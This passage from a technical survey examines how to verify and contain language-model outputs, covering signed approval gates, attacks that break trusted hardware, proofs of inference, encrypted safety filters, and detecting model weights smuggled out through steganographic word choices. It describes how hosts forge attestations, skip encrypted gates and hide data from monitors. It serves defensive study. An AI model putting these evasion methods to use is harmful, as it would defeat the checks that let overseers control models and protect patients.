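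The researchers also ran 30 live requests through Amazon's protected hardware, and the client confirmed all 30. Text typically began to arrive after about 1.3 seconds and ended after about 3.3, so a reader saw unconfirmed text for roughly two seconds. None of these requests needed a second provider, and the researchers tested switching only with simulated providers.

The close-out contains no judgment of the content. For the prescription assistant, the protected program would also have to run a gate and sign the gate's verdict on the complete text. The system also relies on the provider to run the requested model. A close-out can prove that the request went to a particular company under a particular model's name, but not that the company ran that model.

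### Approving one action

Even if a reviewer approves an output correctly, the system that acts on it may do so twice or use an edited copy. *ZeroGate* (Wang, 2026) moves the check to just before the action. A reviewer signs a short-lived *ActionPass* for one specific action, such as writing a particular file to a particular location. The pass specifies who may use it and contains the hash of the content, an expiry time, a nonce, and the policy and circumstances under which the reviewer approved the action.

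When the action is due, trusted software rebuilds the request from the bytes it is about to send, instead of copying the hash from the pass. A gate compares the rebuilt request with the pass. If everything matches, one database transaction marks the nonce as used and saves a receipt before the request goes out.

A pass does not cover a smaller version of the same action. Suppose a company's rules allow refunds of up to $60, and the reviewer signs a pass for $40. A $30 refund is within the rules but needs a new pass. This strictness suits prescriptions, since a dose lower than the approved one can also harm a patient.

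To test what each check contributes, Wang wrote scenarios involving payments, emails, software updates and file storage. Of 1,460 test inputs, the gate should have refused 1,360 and allowed 100. With all the checks in place, it decided every input correctly. A simplified policy without the check for the exact action wrongly allowed 140 inputs, and one without the checks that the policy and circumstances were still current allowed 240. Checking only the type of action and its target, like an ordinary access permission, allowed 1,300. Because Wang wrote both the scenarios and the correct answers, the results show that each check catches something the others miss, but they don't measure how often real attacks would succeed.

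In a separate test, eight programs tried to use the same pass at once, and only one succeeded. An earlier version of the gate read the clock before it waited for access to the database, so a pass could expire during the wait and still work. The pharmacy could make the same mistake in step 8 of its procedure if it checked the order's expiry before the nonce.

With 32 uploads running at once, preparing passes in advance cut the 95th-percentile wait for final permission from 334 ms to about 10 ms. But the average upload took about four times as long from start to finish, because finished passes waited for the rest of their batch. A pharmacy gains little from saving a third of a second, and the patient's circumstances are more likely to change during a longer wait. The gate compares the pass with its own stored copy of those circumstances, so it would miss a new allergy unless somebody had updated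 the copy.

A pharmacy could use an approval receipt with an ActionPass. The receipt would show that the assistant's gate approved the text, and the pharmacy's own system would then issue a pass to dispense the medication once. A prescription with three refills would need a separate pass for each refill.

A database can prevent a pass from being reused only within that database. Two branches of a pharmacy with separate databases could each accept a copy, so each pass should name one branch. Rollback is a danger here too, and a pharmacy could cause it by accident. If its computer failed in the afternoon and staff restored the previous night's backup, the system would have no record of the morning's prescriptions and would accept any of them a second time.

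## How much can the protected hardware be trusted when the host owns the machine?

The protected gates and most of the receipts described so far depend on a chip that keeps secrets from its owner. Since September 2025, researchers have repeatedly extracted such secrets from Intel and AMD server processors. Some used parts costing less than $200, and others used only software.

### Why encrypted memory still leaks

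A protected processor encrypts data on its way to the memory modules. On current Intel and AMD servers, the result depends on three things:

ciphertext = Encrypt(key, address, data)

*TEE Anchor* explains that this encryption is *deterministic*, meaning that identical data at the same address gives identical ciphertext as long as the key stays the same. Someone who watches the memory bus (the wires between the processor and its memory) can't decrypt the traffic but can see when a value repeats. Suppose a gate always writes its verdict, "approve" or "refuse", to the same address. The watcher sees only two ciphertexts there and can learn which is which from one request with a known outcome.

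A program that signs messages handles the same few values many times, in an order that depends on its private key, so the pattern of repeats can reveal the key to someone watching the bus. But a long answer from a model rarely repeats itself this way, so a watcher probably couldn't read exploit code directly off the bus.

Varying the encryption with every write would hide the repeats. Intel's older protected areas for desktop computers did this, but *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) explains that Intel gave it up on servers to raise protected memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte. Even a small language model needs several gigabytes of memory. The server design also lacks *freshness*, so the processor can't tell whether a value it reads is current or old.

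### Attacks that need a visit to the machine

An attacker can watch or disturb the memory bus by fitting an *interposer*, a small circuit board, between the processor and a memory module. Earlier research put the cost of such a setup at around $170,000, but four recent attacks cost far less. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* covers the first, KU Leuven announced the second, Chuang and colleagues describe the third, and *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes the fourth. In the table, SGX is Intel's protection for single programs, TDX is its protection for whole virtual machines, and SEV-SNP is AMD's equivalent of TDX. DDR4 is an older type of memory, and DDR5 is the type in current servers.

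| Attack | Hardware | Cost of parts | What the attacker gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (September 2025) | Intel SGX with DDR4 | Under $1,000 | An attestation key, and with it forged attestations |
| Battering RAM (September 2025) | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 | About $50 | Access to protected memory |
| TEE.fail (October 2025) | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | Under $1,000 | An Intel attestation key and forged attestations; on AMD, signing keys from inside a protected virtual machine |
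| DDRop (September 2026) | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | $159 | Forged attestations and access to protected memory on TDX; less on AMD |

All four attacks assume that the attacker controls the host's software and can open the machine, at least briefly. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, WireTap needs under 45 minutes and TEE.fail about 15. The WireTap researchers used a forged attestation to join the test version of Secret Network, a blockchain that keeps its data private, and the network sent them its master secret.

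Chuang and colleagues extracted their Intel key from a machine that Intel's attestation service rated "UpToDate", its highest status, so a pharmacy that required current firmware would have had no warning. With the key, they could sign a report about any program on any computer. According to the essay, they produced a report with nonsensical measurements, and it still passed at the highest status.

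The attack also undermines attestation for NVIDIA's graphics processors. A graphics processor can attest that it is genuine and in protected mode, but the consumer relies on the main processor's attestation to know that both belong to the same machine. Once Chuang and colleagues could forge the main processor's attestation, they presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own. They passed NVIDIA's check while running their workloads without protection. One of the two applications they broke this way was an interface for a language model.

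DDRop, the newest of the four, exploits the lack of freshness. The device drops some writes to memory, so the processor keeps using old data. After the Battering RAM attack, Intel had recommended a stronger memory-integrity setting. De Meulemeester and colleagues found that this setting prevents an attacker from tampering with someone else's virtual machine. It does not stop a host from starting its own rogue virtual machine and giving it the measurement of a trusted one.

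Lost writes could also affect gates that keep a count. The researchers did not test this, but if the write that moves Das's release counter from 99 to 100 never reached memory, the gate would have no record of the hundredth release.

### Attacks by software alone

Unlike a hacker who has taken over the host's software remotely, a dishonest host can physically open its machines at any time. Some flaws in AMD's chips would let even the remote hacker get past the chips' protections.

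In April 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed an attack on AMD's hardware protections (Tom's Hardware, *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*). The host misconfigures the chip's internal connections at startup, so the chip reports that protection is on when it isn't. The host can then read protected memory and forge attestations. The attack succeeded every time on AMD's Zen 5 server processors, and AMD's advisory also lists firmware updates for the two previous generations. In September, XCA's *Mior* (2026) presented another software-only attack on the same connections, with similar results.

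A firmware update protects a consumer only if the consumer can tell whether the host has installed it. AMD's chips make this possible by signing attestations with a different key for each firmware version. In simplified form, the chip derives the secret for version *v*, which can run from 0 to 255, like this:

secret(v) = the root secret, hashed 255 − v times

Firmware version 10 can compute the secret for version 9 by hashing its own secret once more, but nobody can reverse the hash to get the secret for version 11. A host that reinstalls flawed old firmware should therefore be able to sign only as that old version, and a careful pharmacy rejects those signatures.

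Shen and Qin (*Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, May 2026) defeated this scheme by extracting the root secret using software alone. A host with that secret can sign attestations for any firmware version, including versions AMD hasn't released yet. They demonstrated the attack on Milan (the EPYC 7003 series), the first generation with SEV-SNP. Later generations have an extra firmware check that blocks the first step of the attack.

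AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026) says that firmware from 2021 onward already prevents that first step. Shen and Qin answer that a host can reinstall the older firmware, because Milan has nothing to stop it. When they reported the theft of the root secret, AMD replied that no action was necessary, since the attack depends on the earlier flaw. That reply is weak because a dishonest host can bring the flaw back whenever it wants. A pharmacy should refuse all attestations from Milan chips, which it can do because AMD issues separate certificates for each generation.

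### What a host can do with what it steals

A stolen attestation key defeats the pharmacy's whole procedure for checking receipts.

1. The host creates its own signing key. It writes an attestation which states that this key belongs to the approved gate, and signs the attestation with the stolen key.
2. The patient's app checks the attestation, finds nothing wrong and encrypts the request to the host's key. The host can now read the medical history and the pharmacy's order number.
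3. The host writes a prescription for 50 mg and a receipt that approves it, including the right order number.
4. The pharmacy's checks all succeed, because the host has filled in every field correctly.

Only the pharmacy's own dose limit might still stop this prescription. The host could take the key from a second-hand Intel server and leave its other machines, including the one that runs the model, untouched.

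On AMD's newest chips, Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from a program inside a protected virtual machine, but not the chip's own attestation key. A gate signs its receipts with the same kind of key they extracted, so a host that obtained it could sign receipts in the gate's name, and the attestation behind them would be genuine. If the gate replaced its key every day, a stolen key would soon be useless, but the host could repeat the attack.

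The host can defeat containment in two ways. If it can read protected memory, it can read the model's answers before the gate has checked them. If the host has an attestation key, it can pose as the gated program, get the key that decrypts the weights from the model owner's key server, and run the model without any gate.

The second kind of failure is permanent. The model's owner can't take back weights that the host has copied, and nobody can make a reader forget hazardous instructions. The pharmacy can restore its protection after a theft by revoking the compromised keys and demanding receipts from other machines. But somebody has to notice the theft first, and KU Leuven says that Battering RAM leaves no trace.

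### What the chip makers promise

Intel and AMD do not dispute the physical attacks but say they lie outside their *threat model*, the dangers a product is meant to withstand. In its reply to WireTap and Battering RAM, Intel wrote that its server memory encryption gives limited confidentiality against someone with physical access, and no protection against tampering or replay. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats this position for processors with DDR5. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations. Both companies gave the same answer to DDRop, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*.

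The chip makers offer protection against the host's software and assume that nobody hostile can open the machine. That assumption is consistent with a processor designed for guarded data centers, but it does not cover the host considered here, which also owns the hardware. Chuang and colleagues found that many applications use these chips to remove the need to trust the operator.

AMD sometimes fixes flaws that it considers out of scope. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (August 2026) describes a physical attack that could let someone run their own code on the chip's security processor. AMD called the attack outside its threat model but released firmware to block it on server processors from the 7003 to the 9005 series. AMD could do this because the flaw was in firmware. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that no update can change how its current processors encrypt memory, so those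 machines will remain vulnerable to interposers for as long as they are in use.

TechRadar's *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* describes a new AMD chip family with a layer of sensors that stops the chip from starting if someone interferes with it. Customers will get samples in the second half of 2027 at the earliest. These are specialized chips for fields such as defense and networking, and they don't replace the server processors that host large models.

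### Proving where a machine is

If physical access is the main danger, a consumer needs to know who can get to the machine, but attestation doesn't include that information. The Ritual engineer points out that Google publishes the startup firmware for its protected virtual machines, so anyone with the right processor can run it in a basement. The resulting Intel attestation looks exactly like one from Google's data center.

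An attacker could redirect a connection from a guarded machine to one in the attacker's possession. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that a team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden tested seven ways of tying an attestation to an encrypted connection, and none stopped an attacker from relaying a genuine machine's attestation. The weakness affected Meta's system for private AI processing in WhatsApp.

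Proof of Cloud, an alliance of several organizations, keeps a signed register of which processors are in which data centers. Each processor has a unique identifier in its attestation or the accompanying certificate, which a consumer could use to look up the machine. *TEE Anchor* describes registration as costly, with members inspecting machines in person and voting on additions. According to the Ritual essay, inspection by human witnesses was the only level of verification in operation when the essay was published. A planned second level would use another security chip to link the processor to the data center, and a third would monitor machines continuously. Without continuous monitoring, the consumer also has to assume that nobody has moved or opened the machine since the inspection.

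*TEE Anchor* avoids the shared register. An organization that runs protected machines signs the identifier of each processor it owns and publishes the certificates. The pharmacy first checks the attestation as usual, then looks for a certificate for the same identifier, signed by an organization it trusts. The comparison adds about 5 milliseconds. An attestation key stolen from another machine doesn't help an attacker, because the chip maker's certificate ties that key to the processor it came from. The organization can also revoke a machine's certificate immediately, without waiting for Intel or AMD.

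The design explicitly does not cover attackers who can physically reach the organization's own machines. It also does not cover tampering before delivery, so an organization that buys a used server has to consider whether someone has already copied the server's keys. On Intel hardware, a factory reset gives the machine a new identity.

Each repair asks the consumer to trust someone besides the chip maker:

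| Repair | Whom the consumer trusts as well |
|---|---|
| Proof of Cloud | The members who inspect and vote, and the company that guards the data center |
| *TEE Anchor* | The organization that signs, including its guards, its staff and its purchasing |
| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement, a similar scheme for Intel chips only | The owner that signs |
| AMD's keys for individual cloud companies | The cloud company that holds the key |
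| Amazon's Nitro, which Proof-of-Guardrail uses | Amazon, for both the measurement and the building |

These repairs help when the party that might cheat is a tenant. Suppose a small company offers the prescription assistant on a machine rented from Microsoft. The company controls the software but can't fit an interposer, and an endorsement from Microsoft lets the pharmacy confirm this. If Microsoft were dishonest, its signature would be worthless. So would the signature of a dishonest hospital that runs the model on its own premises and signs for its own machines.

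A reader of the Ritual essay objected that this amounts to trusting Google, Microsoft and Amazon. The engineer replied that the hardware fails when an attacker has physical access to the machine, but that the large cloud companies' guards and access controls make this unlikely. The engineer conceded one remaining threat, that a government could order a cloud company to hand over access and forbid it to tell the customer. The essay also quotes Dionna Glaze, who worked on protected virtual machines at Google. Glaze thinks it was a mistake to claim that the technology removes the need to trust the host. Glaze says its purpose is to make forced disclosure too expensive, and that a large company wouldn't order its staff to steal from customers when one whistleblower could ruin the business. That argument is fairly convincing for a company with billions of dollars at stake, but it gives little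 reason to trust an unknown host with a few servers.

Blockchain projects, which often rely on these attestations to protect money, reached a similar conclusion. According to the essay, every network that published a response to the 2025 attacks either already restricted who could join or began to do so, rather than admitting anyone with a valid attestation.

*Attestable Audit* (2026) proposes using protected hardware to check software that its developer keeps secret. It advises against letting anyone with a reason to cheat host the machine, and recommends a neutral third party, such as a cloud company. A neutral host is easy to find for the prescription assistant, since a cloud company gains nothing from a wrong dose. Finding one is harder for a valuable model, because the largest cloud companies also develop AI and, as Habryka argued, might want a competitor's weights.

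Using more than one host helps only the pharmacy. The Ritual essay notes that when several operators run the same computation, one honest operator is enough to expose a false result. The pharmacy could require receipts from gates at two unrelated companies, so that a forger would need keys that the pharmacy accepts for both. For hazardous instructions, a second host adds another place where the text or the weights could leak.

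## Can cryptography replace trust in the hardware?

A host with a stolen attestation key can forge approval for any prescription. Two cryptographic tools avoid this danger because neither depends on a secret inside the host's chip. A *proof of inference* lets a consumer verify that a stated model produced a stated output from a stated input, which helps with acceptance control. Since November 2026, such a proof has been possible for a very large model in seconds rather than hours. *Homomorphic encryption* lets the host run a model on data it cannot read, which helps with containment, but it is still much too slow for everyday use.

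### How a proof of inference works

Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, describe the building blocks that most of these proofs share. For the prescription assistant, the process would go like this:

1. Someone computes a *commitment* to the model's weights, which is a short fingerprint, and publishes it. Nobody can later swap the weights without the fingerprint failing to match.
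2. The patient sends a prompt. The host runs the model and keeps every intermediate value.
3. The host produces a proof that these values follow from the prompt and the committed weights, and that they lead to the answer.
4. The pharmacy checks the proof against the fingerprint, the prompt and the answer. If the proof is missing or fails, the pharmacy refuses the prescription.

A host that changed 5 mg to 50 mg would have to prove a false statement. The pharmacy doesn't need the weights to check the proof, and a *zero-knowledge* proof reveals nothing about them. But the host still sees the prompt, the weights and the answer, so a proof of inference doesn't help with containment.

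The pharmacy can't repeat billions of multiplications, so it needs a faster way to check the result. Most of a language model's computation is multiplying matrices, and each entry in the result is a long sum. A method called *sum-check* lets the pharmacy verify a sum of 2^n terms in n short rounds, so a billion terms take about 30 rounds.

Take four numbers, 3, 5, 7 and 10, which add up to 25. This polynomial produces them when x and y are each 0 or 1:

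f(x, y) = 3 + 2x + 4y + xy

Suppose the host falsely claims that the total is 26.

1. The verifier asks for the sum over both values of y, with x left open. The true answer is 10 + 5x, but its values at 0 and 1 add up to 25. The host therefore sends something false, such as 10 + 6x, whose values add up to 26.
2. The verifier picks a random x, say 7. The false formula gives 52, where the true one gives 45. The host now has to defend 52.
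3. The verifier asks for f(7, y). The truth is 17 + 11y, which adds up to 45, so the host sends 17 + 18y, which adds up to 52.
4. The verifier picks y = 3. The host's formula gives 71. The verifier works out f(7, 3), gets 50, and rejects the claim.

Two different straight lines cross at one point at most, so the lie goes undetected in a round only if the verifier happens to pick that point. In real systems, the verifier picks from so many numbers that this practically never happens. In the last step, the verifier itself computed the value of f. When f contains the model's weights, the host supplies that value instead and proves that it agrees with the published fingerprint.

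For functions that are awkward to express as sums and products, the host instead proves that each input-output pair it used appears in an agreed table. The random picks can come from a hash of everything the host has sent so far, so the host can produce the proof without exchanging messages and attach it to the prescription.

### From 124 million weights to 400 billion

The host has to do the extra computation needed to produce the proof. AI chips are built for 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, while proofs use numbers of 31 to 256 bits. The proof also has to cover every intermediate value, and these can take up far more memory than the model. According to Xia and colleagues, the earlier system zkLLM took 803 seconds to prove one pass of a 13-billion-weight model over 2,048 tokens.

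A model generates one token at a time, and proving each step separately would mean reprocessing the growing text each time. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) lets the host finish the answer first and then prove that the whole sequence is correct. It handles about 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2, which has 124 million weights, and 86 a minute for the 270-million-weight version of Gemma 3. Verification takes between 1 and 3.7 seconds. Spreading the work over several machines raises the rate to as much as 1,855 tokens a minute. Those speeds would be acceptable for a pharmacy, but it would be unwise to let models this small draft prescriptions.

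*Agree on the Model, Verify the Inference* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026) focuses on who has the power to accept a proof. The client controls the verifier, the program that gives the verdict. A trusted registrar computes the commitments from the weights that the model's publisher submits. The host then proves the computation layer by layer, from the result back to the input, using a method called GKR after its inventors' initials. Some of the remaining checks involve many numbers, all of them public, so the client may send these checks to a separate worker. The worker signs its own result without learning the answer the host claimed, and the client's verifier rejects the proof if the two differ or if the worker returns nothing.

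A dishonest worker can't approve anything alone. If it colludes with the host, the checks the client handed over to it no longer protect the client, but the host still can't lie about the weights.

The prototype is slow. For a model with 124 million weights and an input of eight tokens, proving took 18 minutes and verifying took 2.8 seconds. For a model with 32 million weights, verifying the proofs took 1.56 seconds on one processor thread, about twice as long as running the same computation directly. The client therefore saves no time, but it doesn't have to store the weights.

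The proof also leaves out the beginning and end of the computation, including the step in which the model picks its next word. A graphics processor can repeat these steps in about 16 milliseconds, but the prototype doesn't yet link their results to the proof. A host could therefore prove the middle of the computation honestly and still report a word the model didn't pick.

The commitments in this prototype depend on random numbers that somebody must erase after setup, because anyone who kept them could forge proofs. The host never has to hold these numbers. Liang and colleagues generated theirs inside the test program and say that real use would require a properly certified setup.

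The fastest of these systems with published code is FlashProve, which Anthropic developed with researchers at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. Anthropic describes it in *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026). The team tested it on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights and uses about 17 billion of them for each token. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that a single H100 graphics processor proves about 110 tokens a second. Committing to the weights takes 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that an earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model.

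| System | Largest model tested | Proving | Verifying |
|---|---|---|---|
| GKR prototype | 124 million weights | 18 minutes for 8 tokens, middle of the model only | 2.8 s |
| DeepProve | 270 million weights | 86 tokens a minute | 1 to 3.7 s |
| FlashProve | 400 billion weights | 110 tokens a second | 17 s for a 1,024-token request |

These systems ran on different hardware, so the comparison is rough, but FlashProve's lead is far too large for hardware to explain.

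FlashProve still needs 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as ordinary serving software. If the computing for one prescription normally cost a tenth of a cent, the proof would cost 7 to 9.5 cents. That seems a reasonable price for a prescription, though few people would pay it for casual chat. The proof is about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary pharmacy computer could check it in 21 seconds on a single thread.

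One main obstacle is that FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens at a time, too few for many patients' histories. Another is that it proves a version of the model that computes with whole numbers and always picks the most likely next token. According to Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, the team compared this version with 192 replies that the model had generated in the usual way, and none matched at every position. A looser test tolerates some differences but gives weaker assurance. A strict proof requires the host to serve the whole-number version.

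Always picking the most likely token helps the pharmacy because each prompt then has only one valid answer, so the host can't generate twenty drafts and send the one it prefers.

The software that checks the proof could also have bugs. The team wrote one verifier in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, and proved that it accepts only statements that the security theorem covers. A much faster verifier in C++ agreed with it on every test proof but has no such guarantee. A pharmacy could use the C++ verifier routinely and keep the Lean one for disputes.

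### A proof covers the gate only if the gate is in it

A host can give a perfectly valid proof that the model proposed 50 mg. If the pharmacy wants evidence that a safety check approved the draft, the check has to be part of the computation that the host proves:

answer = Model(prompt), and Gate(prompt, answer) = "approve"

Both the model and the gate need published commitments. If the statement being proved covers only the model, the host can skip the gate and still produce a valid proof. A separate classifier would add proving time, possibly a lot. A check on the model's internal activity, like the one Zhang and colleagues built for their release gate, should add much less because the proof already covers that activity.

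The pharmacy can also run a public gate on its own computer, and then it doesn't need a proof for the gate. But it still needs the proof of inference to know that a plausible dose came from the model and not the host.

Someone also has to check that the fingerprint belongs to the right model. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026) points out that when the weights are secret, a proof shows only that some weights turn this prompt into this answer. A host could invent weights that are trivial to run and produce whatever answer the host wants. To prevent this, whoever tested the prescription assistant should compute the fingerprint from the weights they tested.

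A host could also replay an old proof, just as it could replay an old receipt. Liang and colleagues' format includes a request number with a nonce, and the pharmacy's order number could serve the same purpose.

### Cheaper checks with weaker guarantees

The host could prove less than the full computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) proposes that the host commit to all the intermediate values but reveal only a sample for the client to check. For the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 model, committing took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full proof by zkLLM. The client's check took about 12 milliseconds. Sampling should work well against a host that runs a different model, since most of the values would then be wrong, but a host that altered only a few values would be more likely to escape detection.

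*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) starts from a system that already hides the prompt from the host. The user inserts three extra tokens, called sentinels, at random positions in the prompt, and arranges the model's attention so that the sentinels can't affect the real text. The host runs the model without knowing which tokens are sentinels, and returns the next-token scores at every position. The user then compares the scores at the sentinels with those a trusted party computed in advance.

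The test is very sensitive to changes in the model. The scores differed by at most 10.9 in total when an honest host ran the same model under different conditions, but by at least 471 after one step of further training on a single example. The host can't easily guess where the sentinels are, because three of them can be placed in a 100-token prompt in 176,851 ways.

But the sentinels don't show how the host treated the other positions. If the host leaves out one token at random from a 100-token prompt, it has a 97% chance of missing all three sentinels. Pal and colleagues note that a host would save almost nothing this way, so the gap matters less to a user worried about getting a cheaper model than to a pharmacy, where the missing token could be the name of an allergy. The host would, however, be tampering without knowing what it was removing.

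A variant that adds noise and runs on an existing system for private computation was about 15 times as fast as the best zero-knowledge method of the time for one pass of the 7-billion-weight Llama 2. That comparison predates FlashProve.

*Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference* (Gupta, Katz and Miers, 2026) describes a protocol that uses two servers to provide both privacy and verification. Neither server learns anything about the prompt, and the client checks the result with information that the model's owner published alongside the weights. These guarantees hold even if both servers are malicious, as long as they don't collude. The servers' work takes no longer than running the model normally, and the whole protocol is 11 to 14 times as fast as an earlier private system that had no verification. A client can use the 70-billion-weight Llama 2 model with 179 megabytes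 of storage instead of 140 gigabytes.

Those figures are excellent, but they depend on a pharmacy finding two companies that it believes won't collude against it. The protocol is also designed for models whose weights are public, so it can't be used to contain a hazardous model.

### Computing on text that the host cannot read

Homomorphic encryption allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers without decrypting them:

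Enc(a) + Enc(b) = Enc(a + b)

Enc(a) × Enc(b) = Enc(a × b)

A language model consists largely of additions and multiplications, so a host can run one from start to finish on encrypted data. The host receives an encrypted prompt and produces an encrypted answer, and whoever holds the decryption key decides what anyone reads.

Paul Christiano proposed using fully homomorphic encryption as a release gate in 2010, shortly after Craig Gentry had shown that it was possible. Christiano was worried about a dangerous AI rather than a dishonest host. The AI would run entirely under encryption, so that nothing it did could have a readable effect on the world. A test of its output would also run under encryption and produce a single bit, pass or fail. The keyholder would decrypt that bit first, and would decrypt the output only if it had passed. Christiano acknowledged that the known encryption schemes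 were very inefficient.

Current systems differ from Christiano's proposal in two ways that matter for hazardous instructions. First, the key usually belongs to the person who asked the question, who may be the person who shouldn't read the answer. Second, Christiano's proposal also encrypted the AI's program, whereas current hosts usually have the weights in readable form because this reduces the computation needed. The host can therefore run the model on its own prompts with no encryption and no gate.

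### An encrypted gate

Min, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *HE-Guardrail*, deal with the first of these problems. When a prompt is encrypted, the company running the model can't see that someone is trying to trick it into a harmful answer. Their system therefore runs the safety filter on encrypted data as well. The filter produces an encrypted gate value, g, which is close to 1 if the request looks safe and close to 0 if it looks harmful. The server never learns which it is. It combines the model's answer, Y, with a standard refusal, R:

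Z = g × Y + (1 − g) × R + noise

If g is 1, the user decrypts the answer. If g is 0, the user decrypts the refusal.

In practice g is never exactly 0, because the encryption scheme can only approximate the comparison that produces it. Min and colleagues give an example with a vocabulary of four tokens. The model's token is the first, written (1, 0, 0, 0), and the refusal token is the last, (0, 0, 0, 1). If g is 0.01, the user decrypts:

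(0.01, 0, 0, 0.99)

The largest entry correctly gives the refusal. But a curious user can see the 0.01 in first place and read off the token that the gate was supposed to block. Doing this for every token would recover the whole answer. The server therefore adds random noise, scaled by 1 − g so that it almost vanishes when the request is safe. The user now gets something like:

(0.13, −0.08, 0.15, 0.94)

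The refusal still has the largest entry, and the trace of the blocked token is lost among the noise.

A user who repeats the same refused request many times might be able to average the noise away. In this example, a thousand repetitions would shrink the noise to about a third of the 0.01 trace. The real trace is presumably much smaller, but limiting repeated requests would be a sensible precaution.

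The researchers built the system with three existing filters for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, and the encrypted versions made nearly the same decisions as the originals. One filter checks the prompt, and the other two check the model's internal signals while it processes the prompt. None checks the finished answer, because waiting for it would add too much delay, so the gate may well release a harmful answer to a harmless-looking prompt.

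Min and colleagues trust the server to follow the protocol, including applying the gate, but assume it may try to learn users' data. The user may send any prompt. These assumptions fit an ordinary chatbot company that also wants to protect its users' privacy. A dishonest host could skip the multiplication by g and return Y, and the user would receive the hazardous instructions.

### The cost of computing blind

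*An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a good idea of current speeds. On one H100, the system took 366.4 seconds to run a 128-token input once through all the model's layers, and used 58.9 gibibytes of GPU memory. An earlier method took 1,651.9 seconds on the same task. Without encryption, the same hardware needs a small fraction of a second.

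That was a single pass over the prompt, and each further token of the answer needs more computation. Working around the encryption's limits takes much of the time. The scheme can only add, multiply and rearrange numbers, so the researchers had to replace the model's other functions with polynomials. Each multiplication also uses up some of a ciphertext's capacity for further operations, and restoring that capacity takes a lot of computation.

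### Why encryption does not stop a wrong answer

Fan and colleagues also assume a host that follows the protocol. They have to, because the property that makes homomorphic encryption useful also lets the host compute anything it likes. Suppose the encrypted answer contains a dose of 5 mg. The host can't read the 5, but it can multiply it by zero and add 50:

0 × Enc(5) + 50 = Enc(50)

The result is a perfectly good ciphertext. The pharmacy decrypts it, reads 50 mg, and has no way to tell that anything went wrong.

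The same trick can defeat containment if the host also computes the gate. In an arrangement like Christiano's, a dishonest host could replace the encrypted verdict with an encrypted "pass", and the keyholder would release an output that had not passed the test. The keyholder could prevent this by decrypting the answer privately and running the gate itself, but then it would have to be trusted to read every answer.

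The general remedy is to combine the two tools, so that the host proves it ran the right model and the right gate on the encrypted data. The slowdowns would roughly multiply. As a crude guess, if proving an encrypted computation took 70 to 95 times as long as doing it, as with FlashProve on ordinary text, Fan and colleagues' six-minute pass would take seven to ten hours. The actual time could be shorter because encrypted computation already uses the kind of arithmetic that proofs need, or longer because its data are much larger and FlashProve's speed comes partly from methods designed for one type of model.

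Patients who want privacy and a reliable dose have faster options. One is Gupta and colleagues' two-server protocol. Another is *Maverick* (2026), a protocol unrelated to Meta's model of that name. In Maverick, the client outsources only the model's linear operations, which make up most of the computation, and checks the results. Without privacy, a laptop can generate 7 to 15 tokens a second with the 400-billion-weight Llama 4 model. The protocol can also hide the prompt, but this requires more communication. Because the client does part of the computation, the pharmacy would have to either act as the client or trust the patient's device.

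The hazardous-instructions model is a harder case because the host must not be able to use the weights, so they would have to be encrypted along with the prompt. Every multiplication by a weight would then involve two encrypted numbers instead of one, which is slower still. The host would also have to prove that it had applied the gate. For a model of useful size, protected hardware remains the only practical way to keep unapproved answers from the host, despite the attacks on it.

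## What does an independent check between host and consumer add?

An independent check can catch a host that tampers with answers in ways no consumer would notice or object to. All of the host's traffic passes through a logging point that the host doesn't control, and a separate *verification server* recomputes some of the logged answers to check whether the model produced them. This works well against an attacker who leaks a stolen model a little at a time. It is much less useful when a single answer can do harm, because the check usually happens after the answer has gone out.

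### Weights hidden in ordinary answers

Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, consider an attacker who has taken over the server that runs a company's model, but not the rest of its network. The attacker wants to send the weights to an accomplice outside. Because weights are large, a company can slow theft by limiting how much data leaves its servers, and Rinberg and colleagues say Anthropic has adopted such limits. But inference servers now send out about a terabyte of text a day, roughly the size of a large model, and a company can't cap that text without cutting off its customers.

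The attacker can hide the weights in this text by *steganography*, the practice of concealing a message in innocent-looking data. Suppose "begin" and "start" fit about equally well in a sentence the model is writing. The compromised server writes "begin" to send a 0 and "start" to send a 1. An accomplice posing as a customer asks ordinary questions and reads the bits off the answers. These answers pass a content filter, and the accomplice has no reason to refuse them. A filter for unusual wording fails too, because the attacker can stick to likely words.

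The proposed defense has three parts:

1. The gateway between the customers and the model logs every prompt and answer, along with the model version and the random seed.
2. An isolated verification server picks logged answers at random and re-runs them with trusted copies of the model and its software.
3. Security staff investigate answers that differ too much from the re-run.
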